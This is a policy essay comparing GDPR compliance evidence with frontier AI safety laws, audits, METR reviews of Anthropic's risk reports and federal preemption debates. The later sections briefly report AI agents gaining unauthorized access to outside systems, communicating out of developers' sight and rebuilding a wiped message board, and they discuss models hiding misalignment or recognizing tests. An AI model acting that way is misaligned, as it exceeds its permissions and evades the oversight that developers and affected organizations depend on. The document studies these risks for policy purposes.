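A company can respond to a new law by changing what it does or by writing more documents about what it was already doing. In privacy, the GDPR offers the best chance to distinguish these responses because its duties all began on May 25, 2018. Economists could look for a sudden change at that date and compare companies under the law with companies outside it.

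### Trackers on websites

Most commercial websites load code from other companies to sell advertising, count visitors or play videos. These vendors can often recognize the same person on many sites and record what that person reads and buys. A visitor's browser contacts each vendor directly, so researchers can count the vendors without the site's cooperation.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked vendor use at more than 27,000 leading websites throughout 2018, as seen by a visitor who appeared to be in France. A week after the GDPR took effect, vendor use had fallen by 15%. Three-quarters of the drop came within a two-day window around the deadline, so the law almost certainly caused it. But by the end of the year, vendor use was back to its old level, though use of advertising vendors, which had fallen by 24%, was still down 6%.

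Some of the rebound may be ordinary growth, because websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade. Weak enforcement is another likely reason. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites had time to learn that they could put the trackers back. Over the same months, websites' use of vendors that sell privacy tools, such as consent banners, more than doubled.

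Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, separated the law's effect from the overall growth in trackers. They followed 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019 and compared the change at those under the GDPR with the change at those outside it. Trackers increased in both groups, but publishers under the law ended up with about four fewer each than they would have had without it, a reduction of 14.79%, or roughly 23 trackers instead of 27. The law was most effective against trackers that collect and share personal data.

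The two studies disagree about advertising, where Johnson and colleagues found the largest and longest-lasting cuts but Miller and colleagues found little effect on trackers. Their samples and methods differ, and neither had a perfect comparison group, because foreign sites must also follow the GDPR when they handle Europeans' data. If some comparison publishers cut their trackers for that reason, the law's true effect was larger than the estimate.

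In mobile apps, the law seems to have changed much less. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared apps in the UK version of Google's app store and found that the average app contained about as many trackers as before, from the same handful of companies. The share of apps with more than ten trackers was 15% both before and after the law. A literature summary in *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) reports that after the GDPR, websites embedded fewer trackers and tracking companies shared fewer user identifiers with one another, but the structure of the tracking industry remained largely the same.

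Johnson and colleagues' data suggest that penalties influenced companies even before anyone imposed them. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share. A site with little European business had good reason to be cautious, because the GDPR's maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. If it earned 2% of its revenue in Europe, it could have been fined 4% of its total revenue, or twice its European revenue.

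The cuts also helped the biggest vendors at first. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than Google or Facebook, and a standard index of market concentration, the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares, rose by 17% in a week. In advertising it rose by about 25%, as it would if two of ten equal-sized vendors left and the other eight split the market equally. By the end of 2018, concentration had returned to its old level overall but was about 6% higher in advertising.

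Tracy Miller (2022) of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues in *The Role of Institutions and Policy in Balancing Privacy and Information Sharing* that rules like the GDPR make it harder for small firms to compete with Google and Facebook. The tracker data support this for the first weeks but only weakly after that, though the law may have lost its effect on competition for the same reason it lost its effect on tracking.

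### Apps and stored data

The largest cost estimate comes from the app market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It finds that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. It also estimates that the law would reduce consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third in the long run.

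According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, European apps also became less intrusive, so the study shows that the rules protected users' privacy but also had drawbacks. This result and the finding that app trackers hardly changed can both be true if apps asked for less data but kept using the same tracking companies.

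The counts of apps are more reliable than the estimate of lost value, which comes from a model of how the market would look many years later and leaves out any benefit from better privacy. Some of the missing apps may have existed mainly to collect data, and few people would miss those. But the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, so the law seems to have kept out some apps that people would have liked.

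*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to measure how companies' use of data changed after the GDPR. European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and processed 15% less. The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 22% increase in the cost of data. Data is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

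The drop in stored data is probably the best evidence that the law changed conduct. A company can't lose or misuse data it doesn't have, and paperwork alone doesn't reduce the amount stored on a server. However, the records come from one provider and don't show how much of the reduction was in personal data.

Garrett Johnson, who also worked on the tracker study, reviewed the economic research in 2022 and found that it mostly documented harm to firms, along with some measurable improvements in privacy. The imbalance may partly reflect what economists can measure, because companies record lost sales in their accounts but nobody records the harms that privacy prevents, such as a stalker finding someone's address.

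### Consent banners

Filippo Lancieri, a competition and privacy law scholar, reached a much more negative conclusion in *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (2022). He collected more than two dozen studies of how companies had responded to the GDPR and California's privacy law, and found widespread non-compliance. He blames large companies' market power and the fact that they know much more about their data practices than customers and regulators do. His conclusion is consistent with the studies of trackers and storage, because a company can collect less data than before and still break the law with the data it does collect.

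Consent banners are some of the clearest examples. The GDPR requires consent to be an active and free choice, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 UK websites that used one of the five most popular consent tools. Only 11.8% met the minimum legal conditions, which included making it as easy to refuse as to accept. In a small experiment with 40 people, the researchers found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised the share who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. Companies that depend on tracking therefore gain a lot from a banner that breaks the rules.

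A lawful-looking cookie banner doesn't guarantee lawful conduct either. In 2024 Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues at ETH Zurich published automated tests of 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Their software clicked through each banner and checked which cookies the site set. Among sites that let visitors refuse, about 65% probably kept collecting data after a refusal. The software had to infer what each cookie was for, so it may have misclassified some of these sites, but it is unlikely to have misclassified most of them.

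The banners did give some people a real choice. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a company that collects data for online travel agencies and found that the GDPR reduced the number of consumers it could observe by about 12.5%. Those people had apparently opted out, and the sites had respected their choice.

Specific orders changed cookie banners faster than the general duty to obtain consent did. In January 2022, France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because people could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. The authority applied French cookie law, which adopts the GDPR's definition of consent, and gave the companies three months to fix the problem or owe €100,000 for each day of delay. That April, almost four years after the GDPR took effect, Google announced a "reject all" button for Search and YouTube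 in Europe.

### Inside the companies

The legal scholar Ari Waldman thinks much privacy compliance is symbolic. He borrows the idea from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. Employers set up grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies, and judges came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

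Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff at technology companies and described the results in several articles and in *Industry Unbound* (2021). He argues that compliance staff turn legal duties into forms, training sessions and checklists. For example, a privacy impact assessment is supposed to make a company reconsider a risky product, but a product team may fill it in when the product is nearly finished, and a compliance officer then files it. The company can show the regulator a complete set of assessments even if none of them changed a product.

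Facebook's experience under its 2011 settlement with the FTC fits this account. PricewaterhouseCoopers carried out a required outside assessment covering the two years to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During those two years, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica.

For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers and others in the United States, Germany, Britain, France and Spain. In the United States and Germany, many privacy officers were senior people who helped design products. In France and Spain, they were more often lower-ranking lawyers who handled the company's filings with the regulator.

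Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the American officers' influence to a broad legal duty combined with an active regulator. The FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices didn't list the steps a company had to take, so companies needed someone who could predict what the agency and the public would object to. That person could tell a product manager that a feature might lead to an investigation or bad press. German officers instead drew their power from a law that required companies to appoint them and protected their independence. Detailed rules in France and Spain reduced officers' influence, because a company could satisfy the rules by completing the paperwork.

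Neither account comes from a random sample. Bamberger and Mulligan began with privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders, and people tend to describe their own jobs as influential. Waldman talked to more people lower down in their companies, where the limits of a privacy officer's power are easier to see.

Both accounts could be accurate. A privacy officer may have the chief executive's attention but be unable to follow hundreds of small decisions by engineers. The influence that Bamberger and Mulligan describe also depends on the regulator. An officer who warns of an investigation will lose credibility if none comes, and the company may then decide that completing the forms is enough. The tracker data fit this explanation well, since websites removed vendors when fines seemed possible and added them back when no fines followed.

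This complicates the case for clear duties. A precise definition works well for deciding which incidents a company must report, but a company given a precise list of required documents may complete the list instead of thinking about its product's risks. A broad duty leaves the company more room for judgment, and someone outside the company has to be willing to challenge that judgment.

### The proposal to loosen the GDPR

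On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Some of the changes would mainly reduce paperwork. Companies would have to report a data breach to the authorities only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and they would have 96 hours to report it instead of 72.

Other parts of the proposal would change what companies may do. Information would count as personal data only for a company that could reasonably be expected to identify the person. An advertising company that knows someone only by a code number might then argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to its records. The proposal would also make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without asking for consent.

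The Commission wants stricter rules for cookie banners. Websites would have to let people refuse cookies with one click, and could not ask again for six months. They would eventually have to obey a signal from the browser, much as California businesses must obey Global Privacy Control. Complying only on paper is harder with a browser signal, because researchers can send one and see what the website does.

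The changes need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which can amend them. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged both to reject the new definition of personal data. On the evidence above, it would be sensible to reject that definition but accept the cut in breach reporting. Companies could file fewer breach reports without collecting any more data, but a narrower definition could reverse the reductions in storage and tracking.

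### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

Nobody can repeat the GDPR studies for frontier AI, because there are too few developers and outsiders can't count safeguards the way they count trackers. A fair comparison would at least score the same companies' frameworks against the same criteria before and after January 2026. Stelling and colleagues' 2025 scores could be the baseline. So far, the Future of Life Institute has found that several developers have published fuller frameworks and that most of those developers have weakened their commitments to pause.

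Even a careful comparison couldn't show that SB 53 caused all of the difference. The EU's duties began five months earlier, and its Code of Practice calls for more detail. The models also became much more capable, so developers had more risks to write about.

Anthropic's documents show why longer frameworks might not mean safer conduct. This fall, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, criticized the company's SB 53 framework as weaker than its voluntary policy and said the framework had no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

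A company can, without contradicting itself, support a strict law for everyone and promise little under a looser one that penalizes broken promises. But readers may then learn the least about how the company behaves from the document that has legal force.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the conservative think tank AEI, John Bailey considers compulsory transparency the right starting point. But California still has to decide how much detail frameworks need under SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie study led by Scott Singer, treats this as one of the main choices the state faces in implementing the law.

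### The Illinois audits

Illinois will try to check what companies do with their frameworks by requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers' compliance, starting on January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins describes the Illinois act as the first US law to require such audits.

The developer hires the auditor, who must be qualified and independent. According to a guide to the act by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. That rules out an auditor who owns the developer's shares, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, which is the problem that weakened the paid-for privacy seals.

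The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists much the same subjects for the framework as California's law does. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will run a hacking test before each launch and delay the launch if the model scores above 80%. The auditor can check the test records and the launch date. But if the developer raises the limit to 95% shortly before a model scores 90%, it can launch the model and still follow its framework, provided it changed the document properly.

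The full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, but the public will see less. National Law Review says developers will publish redacted summaries, while Carahsoft says they must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days. A redacted report would be much more useful than a summary alone, because outsiders could see what the auditor had examined.

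The audits could still change conduct in ways that a framework alone wouldn't. Illinois also bans materially false statements about compliance, so an auditor who finds a broken promise may give the attorney general evidence of a second violation. Business customers may also add pressure. National Law Review advises companies that buy AI to require audit summaries in their contracts, and a developer might fix a problem to keep a large customer even if the state never imposed a fine.

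### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models under its voluntary policy, and METR, an outside group, has already reviewed parts of them. Its reviewers assess whether the company's conclusion is right, which is more than an auditor in Illinois will have to do.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the argument in Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed little catastrophic risk through automating AI research. METR thought Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review that took them into account. The review improved the document, but this isn't evidence that Anthropic handled its models differently.

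*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines the risk from misaligned models, which is harder to assess because such models might hide their goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from less pervasive misalignment. The report also lists weaknesses in this argument, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

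The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. But the models are becoming more capable, so the main reason for reassurance gets weaker with each new one. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

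The reviewers also relied entirely on the internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its claims against Anthropic's own records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a lot of other non-public data. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

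| Outside check | Question for the reviewer | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| FTC-ordered assessments of Facebook | Are the company's privacy controls working effectively? | A redacted report, released after a public-records request |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Did the developer follow its own framework? | A summary with redactions, and possibly a redacted report |
| METR's October review | Is Anthropic right that the risk from misalignment is low? | The review, which Anthropic could have vetoed |
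| METR's November review | Is Anthropic right about the risk from automated research? | The review, with any important redactions described |

A compliance auditor could face the same disagreement about thresholds. If a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, the auditor has to know whether the model has reached it. An auditor who accepts the developer's answer could report full compliance even if the safeguards should have been in place months earlier. To judge this independently, the auditor would need technical staff and the kind of access METR had in November. Illinois could ask for both when it decides which auditors qualify, but few organizations can currently do this work, and METR did it because Anthropic chose to give it access.

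## Can state laws survive federal preemption?

Congress can override the state frontier AI laws because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and Congress decides how far it goes. It can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Privacy law has examples of both, and of what happens when Congress leaves a subject to the states.

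### Medical records, spam and data breaches

HIPAA sets a floor for medical privacy. It generally gives a hospital 30 days to hand over a copy of a patient's records, while California law allows 15, so a California hospital has to meet the shorter deadline. If another state allowed 60 days, the federal limit of 30 would still apply there. HIPAA also leaves in place a California law that lets patients claim $1,000 when someone negligently releases their records.

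A federal floor makes more work for companies that operate in several states, and it isn't always obvious which law is stricter. For example, a state law that lets parents read a teenager's medical records gives the parents more access but the teenager less privacy. HIPAA's regulations mostly let states decide whether parents can read those records.

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the federal law on commercial email, largely prevents states from setting stricter rules, though they can still ban false or deceptive emails. In September 2003, California passed a ban on advertising emails to people who hadn't agreed to receive them and had no existing relationship with the sender. It would have let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. The ban was due to start on January 1, 2004, but CAN-SPAM took effect the same day and preempted it. Under the federal act, a company can email strangers until they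 opt out, and individual recipients can't sue.

MX Logic, an email security company, found that only about 3% of the unsolicited commercial email it sampled in 2004 complied with CAN-SPAM. California's ban might not have stopped the rest, because many spammers were as hard to trace as robocallers, but it would probably have changed what well-known retailers did. Congress has barely amended the act since, so a 2003 compromise still limits what states can do about spam.

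CAN-SPAM didn't make the law fully uniform either. In a 2025 case against the clothing chain Old Navy, Washington State's highest court held that the state's email law covers any false or misleading subject line, such as one announcing the last day of a sale that will continue. Retailers facing similar suits have argued that CAN-SPAM displaces the Washington law.

Congress has debated a general law on data breaches since 2005 but has never passed one. After the ChoicePoint scandal, other states copied California's law, and in 2018 Alabama became the last to do so. A company that loses data on people nationwide has to check 50 sets of definitions and deadlines, although it can often send everyone a letter that satisfies the strictest state. Despite these differences, the early laws seem to have modestly reduced identity theft, but Alabamians waited 15 years longer than Californians for a similar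 law.

### The federal privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

Congress came closest to an omnibus privacy law in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have displaced most state omnibus laws but spared BIPA, and it would have let people sue after a two-year delay. Both votes against it came from California Democrats. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, objected that it didn't guarantee the same essential protections as her state's law, and the full House never voted on it. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

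In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act, which again combined a ban on stricter state laws with a right to sue. House Republican leaders objected to the right to sue. Civil rights groups withdrew their support after the sponsors removed protections against discrimination. In June the committee canceled its vote on the bill minutes before it was due to start.

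Both bills offered businesses a single national rule in exchange for giving consumers the right to sue. The trade failed largely because those who had to give something up were already fairly comfortable with existing law. Californians had a strong privacy law, and consumers had no general right to sue most businesses over privacy.

When Congress leaves a subject to the states, they don't necessarily copy the strictest law. The number of states with comprehensive privacy laws rose from five in July 2022 to 19 by the end of 2024, and most of the newer laws resemble Virginia's, which is friendlier to business than California's. Amazon drafted the Virginia law, according to a 2021 Reuters investigation.

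### Attempts to stop state AI laws

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this freeze. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the freeze, voted with the majority once he was clearly going to lose. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, in the annual defense bill, also failed.

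President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

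An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. The argument that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The task force can argue conflict only where there is a federal law on the subject, and Congress hasn't passed a general one on AI. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to pass one.

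The FTC tried to fill that gap on July 1, 2026, when it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast. In the draft, the agency argued that federal regulation already overrides state AI laws such as Colorado's wherever the two conflict, even if Congress never said so. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC probably has the better argument, because a policy statement doesn't bind judges and states have enforced their own consumer laws alongside the FTC's for decades.

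By then Colorado had already changed its law. The 2024 act required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had asked legislators to revise the original act on the day he signed it, more than a year before the executive order.

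Political pressure mattered more clearly in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote a frontier AI bill that cleared a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

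### The FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models. The draft drew opposition from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI thought the draft couldn't even be a basis for "productive dialogue".

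On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports, and disclosures about catastrophic risk. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the provision's targets.

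States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance could probably continue. They could also protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. Whistleblower protection isn't one of the three areas, so California's protections would probably survive too.

The July bill would replace the state duties with federal ones that are stricter in several ways. The table compares SB 53 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

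| | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
| Contents of the framework | A list of subjects | A similar list, with minimum requirements set by a Commerce Department official |
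| Losing control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable |
| Outside checks | None required | Yearly compliance audit; for the largest developers, a licensed body also judges whether safeguards are adequate |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for violating an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model |

Under this bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack. A federal law can therefore give people more protection than the state laws it displaces. However, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

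The bill also leaves gaps. Its federal duties apply only above 10^26 computing operations, but section 9 defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns a model. A company that trained a model with half that many operations would have no duties under the federal act, and no state could require it to disclose how it manages catastrophic risk.

States could also lose their rules as soon as the act passed, because section 9 has no delayed start, while developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until the replacements were ready, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Unlike the June draft, section 9 also has no end date.

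On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal standard a minimum for states instead of a maximum. The bill would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act does and preempt weaker ones. For example, California would keep SB 53's whistleblower protection, and developers there would also have to follow the broader federal rule on incidents. Broadband Breakfast noted on November 29 that Trahan hadn't released the full text.

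A federal floor, which allows stricter state laws, needs a test for which law is more protective. Deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. But if a state required developers to publish every test of whether a model could help build a weapon, the public would learn more about the danger, but the results might also help someone trying to build one. The federal law would need to specify who decides such cases, or companies and states will spend years arguing about them in court.

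### A single standard or stronger state laws

Industry's best argument for preemption is that state rules can contradict each other. Matt Schruers, the head of the trade group CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also warned that states could define AI products differently and that small companies might leave states where compliance was too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

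Conflicting requirements, like those in Schruers's example, matter more than the number of bills. A company can handle two deadlines by meeting the shorter one, as many do after a data breach, but it can't comply with two rules that demand opposite things. The three state frontier laws don't conflict this way so far, because they differ mainly in their deadlines. Industry's argument is stronger against broad AI laws, which cover many smaller companies and differ more from state to state.

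Supporters of a single standard also point out that states could help enforce it. The June draft let state attorneys general receive confidential reports and share enforcement, an arrangement that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) compared to COPPA. The July bill keeps this arrangement. COPPA's record supports sharing enforcement with states. New York's attorney general used it against companies tracking children in 2016, and in 2019 joined the FTC in a $170 million settlement with Google over YouTube. State enforcement would matter even more if the president's appointees didn't want to act.

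State legislators reply that Congress hasn't provided a substitute for their laws. In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze and warning that technology companies would use it in court against state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the debate with Schruers. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, argued at the same debate that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Courts could then resolve any direct conflict between state and federal law in the ordinary way. That wouldn't help a company facing contradictory rules in two states, unless federal law displaced one of them.

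The privacy record mostly supports the states. California wrote the first breach law while Congress did nothing, and Congress displaced the state's stricter email law with CAN-SPAM before it could be tested. CAN-SPAM is also a reason to doubt that Congress would quickly update a federal ceiling on frontier AI rules. But the states' claim to have the only working rules is too strong, because California has announced no penalty under SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act and an agency enforced it well, residents of most states would gain protection they don't have now.

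### The next Congress

The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing that month, but Trahan was still reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

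Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan many AI bills. Cantwell, who is expected to lead the Senate Commerce Committee again, has called for federal safety standards, independent audits and incident reports. None of the six parts of her plan is preemption, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat in November.

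National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* considers preemption by Congress far less likely now, because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. Trahan has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue developers over some AI harms without displacing state law. Leaving state law in place avoids the trade that defeated the privacy bills, but it gives businesses little reason to support either proposal.

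A federal floor would also be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House. At the debate on December 1, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Schruers expected only some federal movement. The New York and Illinois laws will therefore probably take effect on January 1 without a federal statute to displace them.

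## Where frontier AI differs from personal data

The state frontier AI laws rely on tools that privacy regulators have used for decades, such as published policies, incident notices and fines after a breach. Those tools may not work as well for a few companies whose unreleased products could do enormous harm.

### Rare and very large harms

Suppose a data broker does $100 of harm to each of 10 million people over a year, while an AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year in both cases. An enforcement body that stops the data broker after three months prevents about three-quarters of the harm, but one that acts after the AI disaster can prevent little of it.

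This strengthens the case for laws that require precautions, but it weakens the case for copying privacy statutes, which mostly punish companies afterwards.

Legislators also get fewer chances to correct a bad law on frontier AI than one on personal data. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Congress needed three attempts to regulate steamboats properly. In 1838, after the Moselle's boilers exploded and killed about 150 people, Congress required inspections but let each inspector decide what was safe. In 1852, after at least 70 people died in the wreck of the Henry Clay, it set detailed boiler standards and required licenses for pilots and engineers. Enforcement remained local and sometimes corrupt. In 1865 the overloaded Sultana, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection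 service in 1871.

Lindsey concludes that AI laws need technical detail and a central body of experts. But Congress had 33 years of steamboat accidents to learn from, and people could keep using the boats after each one. An AI regulator would have to learn mostly from near misses, so it is a more serious problem that California's reporting rule left out the Hugging Face attack.

Opponents can reply that a disaster nobody has seen may never happen. Lindsey also warns against rules "rooted in fear of the worst outcome one can imagine". These are good reasons to start with light precautions, such as incident reports, rather than to wait for proof.

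### Danger before release

Most companies collect personal data through a product or service, so a privacy regulator can usually wait until it launches to examine it. An AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI had wiped a message board its agents were using to communicate, and the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Anthropic later searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

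This difference strengthens the case for a statute, because customers can't abandon a product that isn't on sale and outsiders can't test it. But the statute has to cover internal work. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered it.

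The draft SAFE AI Act comes closer to testing models early enough. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. Even that might be too late if a model escapes during the test, so the evaluators would also need to check the test environment.

### A handful of developers

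The EU has more than 30 million businesses, and nearly all of them hold some personal data. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. A regulator with a hundred inspectors could assign at least ten to each developer, but if the same hundred enforced European privacy law, each would have 300,000 businesses to watch. Close supervision is therefore practical in frontier AI, which strengthens the case for a statute.

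Each company also has more influence over the rules. According to Lindsey, the largest US meatpackers opposed federal inspection at first but supported it in 1906, once they needed to win back the public's trust. In return, taxpayers paid for the inspectors. The three leading AI developers have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's blueprint specifies preemption in much more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the system would depend on.

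Because there are so few developers, it is also practical to regulate each company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research or computing. The regulator could then examine matters that aren't specific to one model, such as whether an insider could sabotage the company's safety systems. US law often regulates banks and insurers at the company level because their products change quickly.

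Ball and Ramakrishnan also think it is becoming too hard to count the computing power behind a model. A developer may use another model to write training text, restart a failed training run, or let a model keep learning after release. Legislators would have to decide which of these to count, and states could reach different answers.

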